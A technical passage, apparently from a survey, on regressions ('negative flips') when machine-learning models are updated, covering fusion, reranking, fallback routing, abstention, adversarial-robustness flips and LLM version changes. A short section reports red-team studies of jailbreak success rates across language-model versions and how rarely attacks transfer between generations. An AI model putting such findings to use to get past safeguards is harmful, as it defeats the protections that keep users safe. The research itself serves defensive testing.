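$$z(x) = \bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,\frac{z_{\text{old}}(x)}{T} + g(x)\,z_{\text{new}}(x).$$

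The gate takes the new model's features as input and outputs $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The constant $T$ scales the old logits. For the fox photograph from the first section, the old logits were 4.1 for fox and 3.9 for dog, and the new ones were 4.0 and 4.1. With $T = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the combined logits are 4.05 for fox and 4.00 for dog, so the prediction is fox. With $g = 0.9$, they are 4.01 for fox and 4.08 for dog, so the flip remains.

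The gate trains on the ordinary loss, with no penalty for flips. It can lower that loss by relying on the old model wherever the new one is wrong. If the gate trained from the start, it would soon learn to rely on the old model, which already performs well. The new model therefore trains alone until the last epoch (the last pass through the data), when the gate starts training too.

The table shows the NFR, in percent, when a larger BERT or ELECTRA replaced BERT. The tasks are deciding whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a paragraph answers a question (QNLI). The fixed mix gives the old model the same weight on every input.

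| Method | Larger BERT: SST-2 | MRPC | QNLI | ELECTRA: SST-2 | MRPC | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 2.18 | 4.12 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 3.73 | 2.82 |
| Ensemble of 20 new models | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.19 | 3.43 | 2.15 |
| Fixed mix of old and new logits | 1.06 | 1.67 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 3.28 | 0.98 |
| Gated fusion | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.40 | 0.81 |

Gated fusion reduced negative flips by 62% on average with almost no change in accuracy. Out of every 100 flips, it removed about 70 and added about 8 elsewhere. The fixed mix already removed more than half the flips in four of the six columns, so much of the reduction comes from simply using the old model. For the larger BERT on MRPC, the gate reduced flips by a further 0.49 points, which is two of about 400 sentence pairs.

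The ensembles of new models did much worse, and enlarging them from 5 networks to 20 helped little. Lai and colleagues say this is because an ensemble mainly removes flips caused by chance in training.

Gated fusion has to run both the old and new models on every input. The old BERT has 110 million weights and the larger BERT that replaces it has 340 million, so keeping the old model adds about a third to the number of weights. When the new model is ELECTRA, which is the same size as the old BERT, the number doubles. When Lai and colleagues removed the old model after training, accuracy held but negative flips returned to about the same level as without gated fusion.

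Storing the old model's logits for inputs it has already seen takes less computation than running it. For an unseen input, the system uses the logits of the most similar stored input. In the update to ELECTRA on SST-2, the NFR was 1.63% without gated fusion, 1.26% with half the test inputs stored, 0.99% with three quarters stored and 0.71% with the old model running. If using a similar input's logits had no effect, the NFR should be about 1.17% with half the inputs stored and 0.94% with three quarters stored, so this substitution doesn't seem to help.

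Lai and colleagues argue that unseen inputs matter less because users have no earlier answer to compare with. That is reasonable for a repeated search query, but not for the doctor who stopped checking predictions for elderly patients, because she also trusts the system's predictions for new patients.

### Letting the old model choose an answer

A parser or other model with structured outputs can offer several plausible answers to one input. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* uses this in backward-congruent reranking. The new model proposes ten candidates, and the old model picks the one to which it gives the highest probability:

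$$y^* = \underset{y \,\in\, \text{new model's candidates}}{\arg\max}\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose someone asks a virtual assistant for a route to the airport. The new model ranks an analysis with the airport as the starting point slightly above one with the airport as the destination. If the old model gives the second analysis a higher probability, the assistant uses that one. The old model only reranks the new model's list of analyses, so it can't restore an answer missing from that list. Reranking would make little sense for a classifier with few classes, because a list containing every class would always produce the old model's answer.

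The candidates need to differ from one another, but beam search, the usual way to find a model's most probable outputs, tends to return near-copies. Cai and colleagues got better results by leaving dropout on at prediction time, so each candidate comes from a slightly different version of the network. The table shows whole-output results, in percent, for an assistant's parser after a move to a larger language model.

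| How the new model proposes candidates | Accuracy | NFR |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 87.04 | 3.16 |
| Beam search | 87.61 | 1.63 |
| Dropout, 10% of units off | 88.01 | 1.26 |
| Dropout, 30% of units off | 87.49 | 0.69 |
| Dropout, 40% of units off | 87.26 | 0.72 |

More dropout makes the candidates more varied but individually worse. Accuracy in every row is still higher than the new model's alone, even though the old model, which chose among the candidates, was only 85.67% accurate. Cai and colleagues suggest that the two models are good at ruling out different wrong answers.

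A selector that knew the right answers and chose among the same candidates to avoid flips would still have had an NFR of 0.65%. The old model is already close to that limit, so reducing flips further would require better candidates. Accuracy has much more room to improve, since a selector that always chose the most accurate candidate would have reached 92.68%.

Reranking also worked when the new parser built its sentence trees by a different procedure. It reduced the NFR for whole sentences from 3.73% to 1.20%, while an ensemble of five new parsers reduced it to 2.83%. Across the tested updates, reranking lowered the negative flip impact (the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips) by an average of 58% for grammatical parsing and 73% for assistant requests.

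The team has to keep both models in memory and generate ten candidates for each input. It can generate the candidates in parallel, and scoring is faster than generating, about five times as fast for the assistant's parser. The delay may therefore be small, but the method still takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues propose compressing the old model by distillation but leave this for future work.

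### Updating stored predictions on a budget

Some systems store their predictions. A photo service, for example, may label each picture once and look up the label whenever the owner searches. When a better model becomes available, the service must decide which pictures to label again and whether to overwrite the old label when the new one differs. It usually doesn't know the correct labels. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) treats both decisions as questions of probability.

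For each picture, their method keeps a belief $p(k)$ that the true label is $k$, starting with equal belief in every class. Let $\pi_t(i,k)$ be the probability that model $t$ predicts class $i$ when the true class is $k$, which one can estimate from labelled data elsewhere. When model $t$ predicts $\hat{y}_t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(k) = \frac{\pi_t(\hat{y}_t, k)\; p_{t-1}(k)}{\sum_j \pi_t(\hat{y}_t, j)\; p_{t-1}(j)}.$$

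Suppose the classes are fox, dog and cat. The old model is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly, and it labelled a picture fox. The beliefs about the picture's true class are then 80% fox, 10% dog and 10% cat. A new model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors also split evenly, labels the picture dog. Fox gets 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, dog gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and cat gets 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Dividing by their sum gives 30% fox, 67% dog and 4% cat.

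If the service can afford to run the new model on only some pictures, it chooses those with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely the belief is spread over the classes. Träuble and colleagues compare three rules for overwriting a label:

- MaxBelief always stores the most probable label, so it changes fox to dog.
- MaxBeliefMinEntropy changes the label only if the entropy has fallen. In the example it rises from 0.64 to 0.75, because the models disagree, so fox stays.
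- CostRatio changes the label only if the new label is more probable than the stored one by a chosen factor. If a negative flip costs ten times what a correction is worth, the factor is ten. Dog is only 2.25 times as probable as fox, so fox stays.

A factor of ten is very cautious. If every class has the same accuracy and errors are spread evenly, the ratio after one disagreement is the new model's odds of being right divided by the old model's. For ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, with the ImageNet accuracies in the first section, that is about 1.5, so the rule would block every change at the first update, corrections as well as negative flips. The rule becomes more useful as evidence builds up. If a third model, 95% accurate, also labelled the picture "dog", the ratio would rise to about 86.

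Träuble and colleagues report that their approach gave far fewer negative flips than alternative strategies, with competitive accuracy, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, another set of object photographs. Its weakness is assuming that, for a given true label, the models err independently. Networks trained on the same images share many errors, which is why relative NFRs on ImageNet are far below 100%. If two models make the same mistake, the method treats them as two separate pieces of evidence for the wrong label. The resulting estimate is overconfident, which also makes a later model less likely to be used to check the picture. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption probably doesn't hold exactly and treat it as a useful approximation.

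This method needs the least computation of those that use the old model's predictions. No old model has to keep running, and the new one runs only on as many images as the compute budget allows. The service stores either the current label probabilities for each image or the past predictions needed to recalculate them.

### Sending risky inputs back to the old model

For live requests, a team can use the new model by default and send risky inputs to the old one. A perfect router would send exactly the negative flips to the old model, adding the whole NFR to the new model's accuracy. In the 10,000-input example, accuracy would rise from 92% to 95%. No choice between the two models' answers could do better, because both are wrong on the other 5%.

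A real router also sends back some inputs that only the new model gets right. If it catches a share $r$ of the negative flips $N$ and loses a share $q$ of the positive flips $P$, accuracy changes by

$$rN - qP.$$

If an update causes 300 negative flips and 500 positive flips, a router improves on the new model's accuracy only if the share of negative flips it sends back to the old model is more than 5/3 of the share of positive flips it sends back. Sending back a random 10% of inputs would recover 30 correct answers and lose 50. For a given negative flip rate (NFR), the more an update improves accuracy, the harder it is for a fallback to improve it further.

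In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (August 2026) looked for signals that could guide such a router. They compared five pairs of successive language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with seven to nine billion weights. They also tested the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case, because the new model is much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

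Some signals come from a single model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the two models. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much more probable the new answer is under the new model than under the old one. Token KL measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ throughout the answer. Sheng and Lu evaluated each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random input without one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

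They first considered only inputs that the old model had answered correctly. The best signal depended on the task:

- On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the strongest predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro.
- On GSM8K, confidence was usually sufficient, and comparing the models added little.
- On MATH, likelihood drift and token KL improved on confidence alone by about 0.06 to 0.09 for three of the five pairs.
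- On programming, the same two signals helped most often, but not for every pair. HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per pair, so its results are uncertain.

The old model's confidence was useful on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 for the five main pairs. For Llama 2 to Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.30, which means the old model was typically more confident on the questions that flipped. Combining several comparison signals rarely did better than the best one alone.

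These results assume that the router can identify the inputs the old model got right, but in deployment it usually can't. When Sheng and Lu included all inputs, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the old model was right. Both models fail many of the low-confidence questions, and sending those to the old model doesn't help. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less, for example from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval for Qwen 2 to 2.5. In other cases it also fell sharply, as it did from 0.75 to 0.63 on MBPP for the same pair.

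Sheng and Lu then tried a fallback that sent the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. The counts in the table follow from their percentages. The last column gives the change in accuracy from the comparison signal, in percentage points.

| Update and task | Negative flips | Caught by a comparison signal | Caught by confidence | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 12 | 18 | −0.3 |
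| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 26 | 8 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 5 | 0 | +1.8 |

Only the Gemma update gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or three of the 164 problems. A perfect router would have gained 17. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team should expect a smaller gain from a signal it chooses in advance. They present the test as a proof of concept, and it is too small to justify using a fallback without further testing.

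A fallback that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be worthwhile if new errors do extra harm. On GSM8K, the comparison signal recovered 12 old successes and lost about 16 corrections. If an ordinary error does harm $e$ and a new one does additional harm $t$, this trade is worthwhile when $12(e+t) > 16e$, or $t > e/3$.

How much the old model has to run depends on the router's signal. If the router uses only the new model's confidence, the old model answers only the 10% of requests sent back to it. A comparison signal requires running the old model on every request, and the one that worked for Gemma also requires it to write a full answer each time. That signal also needs access to the models' internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The old model must stay available in either case, though a staged rollout, which moves users to the new model gradually, would keep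 it running for a while anyway.

### Abstaining with a cap on lost answers

A system can also decline to answer. Teaching a model to do this is itself an update that can cause negative flips, because the model may start refusing questions it used to answer correctly. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, proposes ReFrain, which limits these losses directly. ReFrain uses only one answering model and sends nothing to an older one.

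The main test used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Every question offered "none of the above", which was the right choice when the question had no valid answer. ReFrain works in three steps:

1. Train a simple linear classifier on the logits for the first token of the answer, to estimate whether the question is answerable.
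2. On separate labelled questions, find the highest threshold that loses no more than a chosen share of the model's correct answers.
3. When a question scores below the threshold, replace the model's answer with "none of the above". Leave every other answer unchanged.

The table compares this with other ways of adding abstention to the same model. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. EmbLoRA, an earlier method, trains the model further with an added signal of how well the image and text match.

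| Method | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | – | – | 54.63% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 0 | 0 | 61.94% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% allowed | 8 | 0 | 74.05% |
| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.16% |
| EmbLoRA | 62 | 41 | 64.65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on abstention | 140 | 33 | 87.47% |

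EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers to answerable questions, although it lowered accuracy on them by only 0.37 points. ReFrain can't correct any answers to these questions because it never replaces one substantive answer with another. Ordinary fine-tuning would be the better choice if wrong answers to unanswerable questions do much more harm than losing correct ones.

The cap applies to the questions used to set the threshold, so new questions can still produce losses. Zhang bounds this risk for the setting that allows no losses. The threshold came from 183 groups of questions, each built around related images. A new group drawn in the same way can lose a correct answer only if it contains the lowest-scoring correct answer of all 184 groups, which has a probability of at most 1/184, or about 0.54%. The bound doesn't cover questions from another source. In the test, the same setting lost two correct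 answers on one model without the earlier fine-tuning and four on another.

ReFrain adds little computation because its classifier uses logits that the model already computes. A team could use the same calibration step for a fallback, measuring on labelled inputs how many of the new model's correct answers each threshold would lose and capping that number. The team would still need a signal that detects negative flips, since ReFrain's classifier was built to recognise unanswerable questions.

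## Updates that weaken resistance to attack

The flips described so far occurred on unmodified inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. The attacker searches the allowed changes for one that raises the model's loss enough to change its answer.

An attack that finds no successful change to an input against the old model can find one against the new model, even if the new model resists attack better on average. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) call this a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*.

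### Why these flips are harder to measure

The attacker's budget limits how far each number in the input can move. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel with a red value of 120, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can take any value from 112 to 128. Let $x'_j$ be the most damaging version of image $j$ that the attack finds against the old model, and $x''_j$ the most damaging one against the new model. With $m$ test images and right labels $y_j$, the robustness flip rate is

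$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{old}(x'_j) = y_j \ \text{ and } \ \text{new}(x''_j) \neq y_j\big].$$

An ordinary flip can be detected by comparing one prediction from each model, but detecting a robustness flip requires searching for a change to the input that fools the model. The search has to be run separately on each model because a change that fools one may not fool the other. Finding such a change proves that the model is vulnerable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, since a different attack might succeed. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, describes a long cycle in which new kinds of attack defeated the defences built against earlier ones.

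A weak attack on the old model produces false regressions. Suppose both models are vulnerable on the same 4,000 of 10,000 images, so there are no real flips. If the attack succeeds on only 95% of them against the old model but on all of them against the new one, 200 images look like flips. Using equally strong attacks doesn't fully solve the problem. If each attack misses a random 5%, then 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 190 images still look like flips. A weak attack on the new model misses real regressions.

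One check that takes little compute is to try each input change that fooled the new model on the old one. If it fools the old model too, that model was already vulnerable and the flip isn't real. Repeating the attack from several random starting points also makes it less likely to miss vulnerabilities in either model.

### What a flip costs a malware detector

Antivirus products usually store signatures that block exact copies of known malicious files, whatever the model predicts. The model is needed to catch modified versions. An attacker can keep a stock of modified files and retry them after every update, so a flip rate of 0.1% on test files doesn't mean that only 0.1% of attacks will succeed. Once one version gets through, the attacker can send it to thousands of victims.

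Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, measured such flips at the security company FireEye, using a public set of 1.1 million Windows program files. Adding the detector's recent mistakes to the training data and retraining it raised accuracy from 99.10% to 99.33% but caused 246 new errors, or 0.12% of the test files. Some such errors let malware through, while others block harmless programs and may require staff to revise the lists of exceptions that compensate for the model's mistakes.

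This detector consisted of 1,000 decision trees, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks. Keeping those trees and adding 100 new ones reduced the new errors to 113, with 99.34% accuracy. Building a new detector while giving less weight to files the old one had misclassified reduced the new errors to 0.09%, with 99.38% accuracy. Krisiloff suggests that some of those files had wrong labels, which would explain why accuracy also rose.

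Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied detectors that learn from three months of apps at a time. In one set of 75,000 apps, updating a small neural network on only the newest apps caused an average negative flip rate (NFR) of 3.17% on malware and 0.48% on harmless apps. Adding Yan and colleagues' focal distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, lowered the NFR on malware to 1.05%. Recall, the share of malware detected, barely changed, at 83.7% compared with 84.0%.

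The same treatment worked badly for a larger network that reads an app's sequence of instructions. It reduced the malware flip rate from 7.08% to 3.35%, but recall fell from 76.3% to 63.9%. Per thousand malicious apps, an update caused about 37 fewer new misses, but the detector missed 124 more apps in total. Retraining on all the accumulated data gave a lower flip rate (2.91%) and higher recall (85.2%), but this becomes impractical as the data grow.

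Imitating the old detector can also make it harder for the updated one to adapt to new threats. On current and later apps from a second dataset, focal distillation lowered the small network's malware flip rate from 2.09% to 0.76%, but it also lowered recall from 70.8% to 61.9%. Ghiani and colleagues acknowledge that preserving old decisions may not be worthwhile where malware quickly becomes obsolete.

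Both malware studies counted ordinary flips on existing files. Neither ran a new attack against each detector, so a determined attacker would probably find more weaknesses.

### Seven robust image models

Angioni and colleagues ran fresh attacks on seven CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models built to resist adversarial examples. They attacked each model on 2,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The robust error, the share of images on which the attack succeeded, ranged from 44.15% for the weakest model to 36.70% for the strongest. They then treated every ordered pair of models as an update. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates, in percent. Each row divides the pairs by whether the new model was better or worse on that row's measure.

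| | New model better on average | New model worse on average |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness flips | 2.50 to 6.30 | 5.25 to 10.90 |
| Ordinary negative flips | 1.32 to 4.09 | 3.64 to 6.49 |

The 6.30% came from an update that lowered the robust error from 41.55% to 40.65%. Even so, the attack succeeded against the new model on about one in nine of the images where it had failed against the old one. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest still caused 3.25% robustness flips.

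An ordinary regression set, which contains only unaltered images, would miss nearly all of these losses of robustness. For fewer than about 0.03% of the CIFAR-10 images, the old model had withstood the attack and the new model failed even without a perturbation.

The study doesn't compare two training runs of the same robust model, so it has no noise floor. Its figures still give a rough idea of how much the attack's results vary. Reversing an update turns its negative flips into positive ones, so the negative flip rates in the two directions should differ by exactly the change in robust error. The reported differences are off by up to 0.35 percentage points, or seven images, probably because the attack didn't always give the same result. This variation is too small to explain flip rates of 2.5% or more.

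### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by repeatedly finding damaging changes to the training images and training on the changed versions. Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) adds imitation of two other models. The team starts from a source model, a stronger model that it already has and would otherwise deploy, and fine-tunes it with the loss

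$$\gamma\, L\big(y, f(x')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x'), f_{\text{source}}(x')\big) + \beta\, \mathbf{1}\big[\text{old}(x') = y\big]\, D\big(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image, $L$ is the ordinary loss and $D$ is the distance between two models' logits, as in focal distillation. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

The first term trains the new model to give the right label. The second keeps it close to the source model on every image, because the source model is better on average and matching the old model everywhere would bring back its weaknesses. The third pulls the new model's logits towards the old model's, but only where the old model still classifies the perturbed image correctly. For example, it applies to a perturbed photograph of a fox that the source model misclassifies and the old model gets right, but is zero if both models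 misclassify it.

The third term's condition checks only one perturbation, the one the attack found against the model being trained. The old model may withstand that perturbation but fail against another, so the term also applies to some images on which the old model wasn't fully robust.

Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with simple replacement, which deploys the source model unchanged, and with focal distillation. They used ten CIFAR-10 updates in which the source model was more accurate and more robust than the old one. The table gives averages of their results, in percent.

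| Method | Error | NFR | Robust error | Robustness flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement | 12.06 | 2.87 | 39.19 | 4.93 |
| Focal distillation on unaltered images | 7.44 | 1.28 | 54.33 | 15.97 |
| Focal distillation on perturbed images | 9.47 | 1.74 | 43.56 | 7.08 |
| RCAT | 10.44 | 1.87 | 39.48 | 4.75 |

Ordinary focal distillation, the core of positive-congruent training, gave the fewest ordinary flips but badly damaged robustness. In the worst case, the robustness flip rate rose from 5.25% with simple replacement to 40.35%, while ordinary error fell from 12.89% to 5.35%. The damage may come more from fine-tuning on unaltered images than from distillation; the study can't rule this out because it didn't test plain fine-tuning. A team that reduces ordinary flips in a robust model needs to retest it under attack afterwards.

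RCAT cut ordinary flips by about a third and left robust error nearly unchanged. Its effect on robustness flips is much less certain. The average reduction was 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four images in 2,000, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.5 points that Angioni and colleagues give for a single rate. In three of the ten updates, RCAT caused more robustness flips than simple replacement.

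The evidence from ImageNet is better. With a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 test images, RCAT reduced robustness flips in all four updates, from an average of 2.44% to 1.88%. However, the fine-tuning used 36,000 more images from the same collection as the test images, and the study didn't test the same fine-tuning without the old model's term. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training. Focal distillation on perturbed images led to slightly fewer robustness flips than RCAT in two of the four updates.

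RCAT's improvement lasted when Angioni and colleagues applied the four updates in sequence, using each new model as the old model for the next update. RCAT's robustness flip rate stayed between 1.58% and 2.02% per update, compared with 1.94% to 3.98% for focal distillation on perturbed images. These rates compare consecutive versions, so they don't show how many of the first model's successes survived all four updates.

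The researchers chose the weights by minimising the sum of the two flip rates on validation images, which treats both kinds of flip as equally harmful. A team whose model faces real attackers should probably give robustness flips more weight.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Angioni and colleagues also prove that capping new failures does not have to slow learning. Let $L(f)$ be a model's true error rate and $L_0(f)$ its true error rate on inputs the old model got right. The ideal model $f^*$ has the lowest $L(f)$ among models with $L_0(f) \le \epsilon$. In training, these rates can only be estimated from $n$ examples, $n_0$ of which the old model got right.

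The theorem assumes that, with high probability, the measured and true error rates differ by at most $B$ on all inputs and $B_0$ on the old successes, for every model that training could produce. These margins shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_0}$. Let $\hat f$ be the model with the lowest measured error among those whose measured loss of old successes is at most $\epsilon + B_0$. Then

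$$L(\hat f) \le L(f^*) + 2B, \qquad L_0(\hat f) \le \epsilon + 2B_0.$$

The ideal model's true loss of old successes is at most $\epsilon$, so its measured loss is at most $\epsilon + B_0$, which satisfies the relaxed cap. The trained model has the lowest measured error under that cap, so its measured error is no higher than the ideal model's. Each measured error may be off by up to $B$, so the trained model's true error exceeds the ideal model's by at most $2B$, which proves the first result. For the second result, the trained model's true loss of old successes can exceed the relaxed cap by at most another $B_0$.

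For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.5% and $B_0$ is 1 percentage point with 10,000 old successes, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 2.5%. With 40,000 old successes, $B_0$ halves and the limit falls to 1.5%. The same argument applies to robustness flips if an error is defined as failing on at least one allowed perturbation.

The guarantee applies only to an average, so all the losses it allows could occur on one rare kind of input.

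The assumption about $B$ is also hard to satisfy for deep networks. A network large enough to memorise its training examples could be right on all of them and wrong almost everywhere else. $B$ has to cover that possibility, so it may be close to 100 points, in which case the limit gives no useful guarantee. More data would eventually shrink $B$ for a network of fixed size, but teams often enlarge the network when they add data.

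The theorem also assumes that the training examples are independent of the old model. If the old model trained on them, it may get nearly all of them right, including many that resemble inputs it would normally fail on. The CIFAR-10 experiments probably violate this assumption, because they fine-tune on the standard training images.

RCAT and focal distillation use a penalty instead of a cap, and the two aren't always equivalent. Suppose training could produce only three models.

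| Model | Error (%) | Old successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 4 |
| B | 9.2 | 2 |
| C | 10.0 | 0 |

With a cap of 2%, B is the best choice. With a penalty of $\mu$ per point lost, A, B and C score $8 + 4\mu$, $9.2 + 2\mu$ and 10. B beats A only if $\mu$ is above 0.6 and beats C only if $\mu$ is below 0.4, so B is not the best choice for any value of $\mu$.

Angioni and colleagues support replacing the cap with a penalty with work on simpler problems, such as support vector machines. The loss in those problems is convex, meaning that averaging two solutions never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Deep networks don't have this property, as the high-loss weight averages in the previous section show. RCAT's penalty also measures distance from the old model's logits, not the share of old successes lost. A team that needs a cap therefore has to check after training that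 the new model stays within it on held-out inputs under attack.

### Robustness between versions

Improving robustness can itself cause negative flips on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the ten most robust models in each of its categories are 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate on these images than the median model trained without defences against attack. Since the NFR can't be smaller than the drop in accuracy, replacing a typical undefended model with one of these would, on average, turn correct predictions into errors on at least that share of unaltered images.

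Language models don't always become more robust from one version to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% after a point release. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compared four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that attacks succeeded most often against the third in each of three repeated runs. This evidence is suggestive but limited. Both studies report averages, so neither gives the number of individual requests on which a newer model became vulnerable.

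The Gemma study also found that attacks which made one model generation produce harmful content worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Testing a new version with old attacks can therefore make it look much safer than it is, so defenders have to search for new attacks at every update.

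## Updates to language models

When a model's output is text, the choice of what counts as a right answer can determine whether an update looks like a regression or an improvement. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and sent each reply unedited to an online judge that runs code against tests. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%, so at least 21 problems flipped negatively. But the June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The update therefore meant at least 21 new failures for anyone whose software runs the replies directly, but a net gain of nine problems for anyone who copies out the code by hand.

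Prompts also complicate the comparison, because users find a wording that works by trial and error on one version of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) point out that a changed model may still have an ability but need a slightly different prompt to show it. A team can distinguish a lost ability from a need for a different prompt by testing the new model with the old prompt and then with one tuned for it. The first test shows what will break on the day of the switch, and the second shows which failures will remain after users adjust their prompts. Both tests should be repeated, since a model that samples its text can change its answer without any update.

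Users of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, may have no say in the update. The provider decides when to switch and whether to switch back, as when OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update in 2025. In 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models for only a few months. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained about the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

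### Adapters on a new base model

Many companies take a general base model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each task. When the base model changes, they have to retrain every adapter. *MUSCLE* measured the flips this causes, with adapters trained the same way before and after each update. The tasks included choosing the likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives some of the results, in percent. The compatibility adapter is the paper's remedy.

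| Update and task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | NFR | Accuracy, compatibility adapter | NFR, compatibility adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.74 | 72.91 | 10.27 | 79.53 | 6.10 |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.86 | 74.76 | 11.59 | 79.27 | 7.62 |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.45 | 33.09 | 8.49 | 36.66 | 7.58 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.76 | 78.02 | 3.09 | 77.86 | 3.33 |
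| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.02 | 48.18 | 5.88 | 50.68 | 4.17 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.41 | 30.02 | 2.01 | 26.99 | 1.97 |

The paper reports that flips are rarer when the new model is much better, but a low NFR can be misleading if the old model solved few problems. In the last row, the old model solved only 3.41% of the problems, so an NFR of 2.01% means the new model fails on 59% of those. None of these comparisons includes an adapter retrained on an unchanged base model, so they don't show how much of the NFR is noise from adapter training.

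*MUSCLE* also argues for consistency among wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, it counts changes from one wrong answer to another as well as negative flips. It reasons that users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Suppose an assistant always leaves the tax out of an invoice total, and an accountant has learned to add it. If the new version includes the tax but leaves out the delivery charge, her correction makes the total worse, although this doesn't count as a negative flip. The argument is convincing for mistakes regular enough to learn but weak for unpredictable errors, and the paper doesn't test it on users.

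The compatibility adapter starts as a copy of the new model's ordinary adapter and trains further, with the old and new models as teachers. For each token $i$ of the training text, let $D$ be the divergence between a teacher's probabilities and those of the adapter in training. Let $m_i$ be 1 if that adapter currently predicts the wrong token and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,D_i^{\text{old}} + (1-m_i)\,D_i^{\text{new}}\Big].$$

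When the adapter predicts the wrong next word, the loss pulls it towards the old model's probabilities, and when it predicts the right one, towards the new model's. The adapter is therefore pulled towards the old model even where that model was also wrong, which helps to keep wrong answers consistent. In the Llama update, this rule cut the NFR on PIQA by 34%, compared with 26% for following the old model on every token and 20% for following it only where it was right. Yan and colleagues had similarly found that image classifiers did worse when they imitated only the old model's correct predictions than when they imitated all of them.

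The headline 40% reduction comes from the first row of the table. Some of it reflects better accuracy, which rose by 6.6 points. The relative NFR, which corrects for this, fell from 52% to 41%, or by about a fifth. *MUSCLE* suggests that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. Longer training may also have contributed, but the paper's comparison includes no variant that continues training without the old model.

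The method had little effect on the NFR when the old model was much weaker, and in one case raised it slightly. The method also matches probabilities token by token, so the paper leaves out updates that change how a model divides text into tokens, such as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### Compressing a model

A compressed model should behave like the original while using fewer resources. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantized versions with the 16-bit original on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Only one version, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit calculations, had a negligible number of flips. These figures count flips in both directions, so the NFR is about half as large when accuracy is unchanged. On GSM8K, where an answer takes several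 steps, 12% to 30% of answers flipped.

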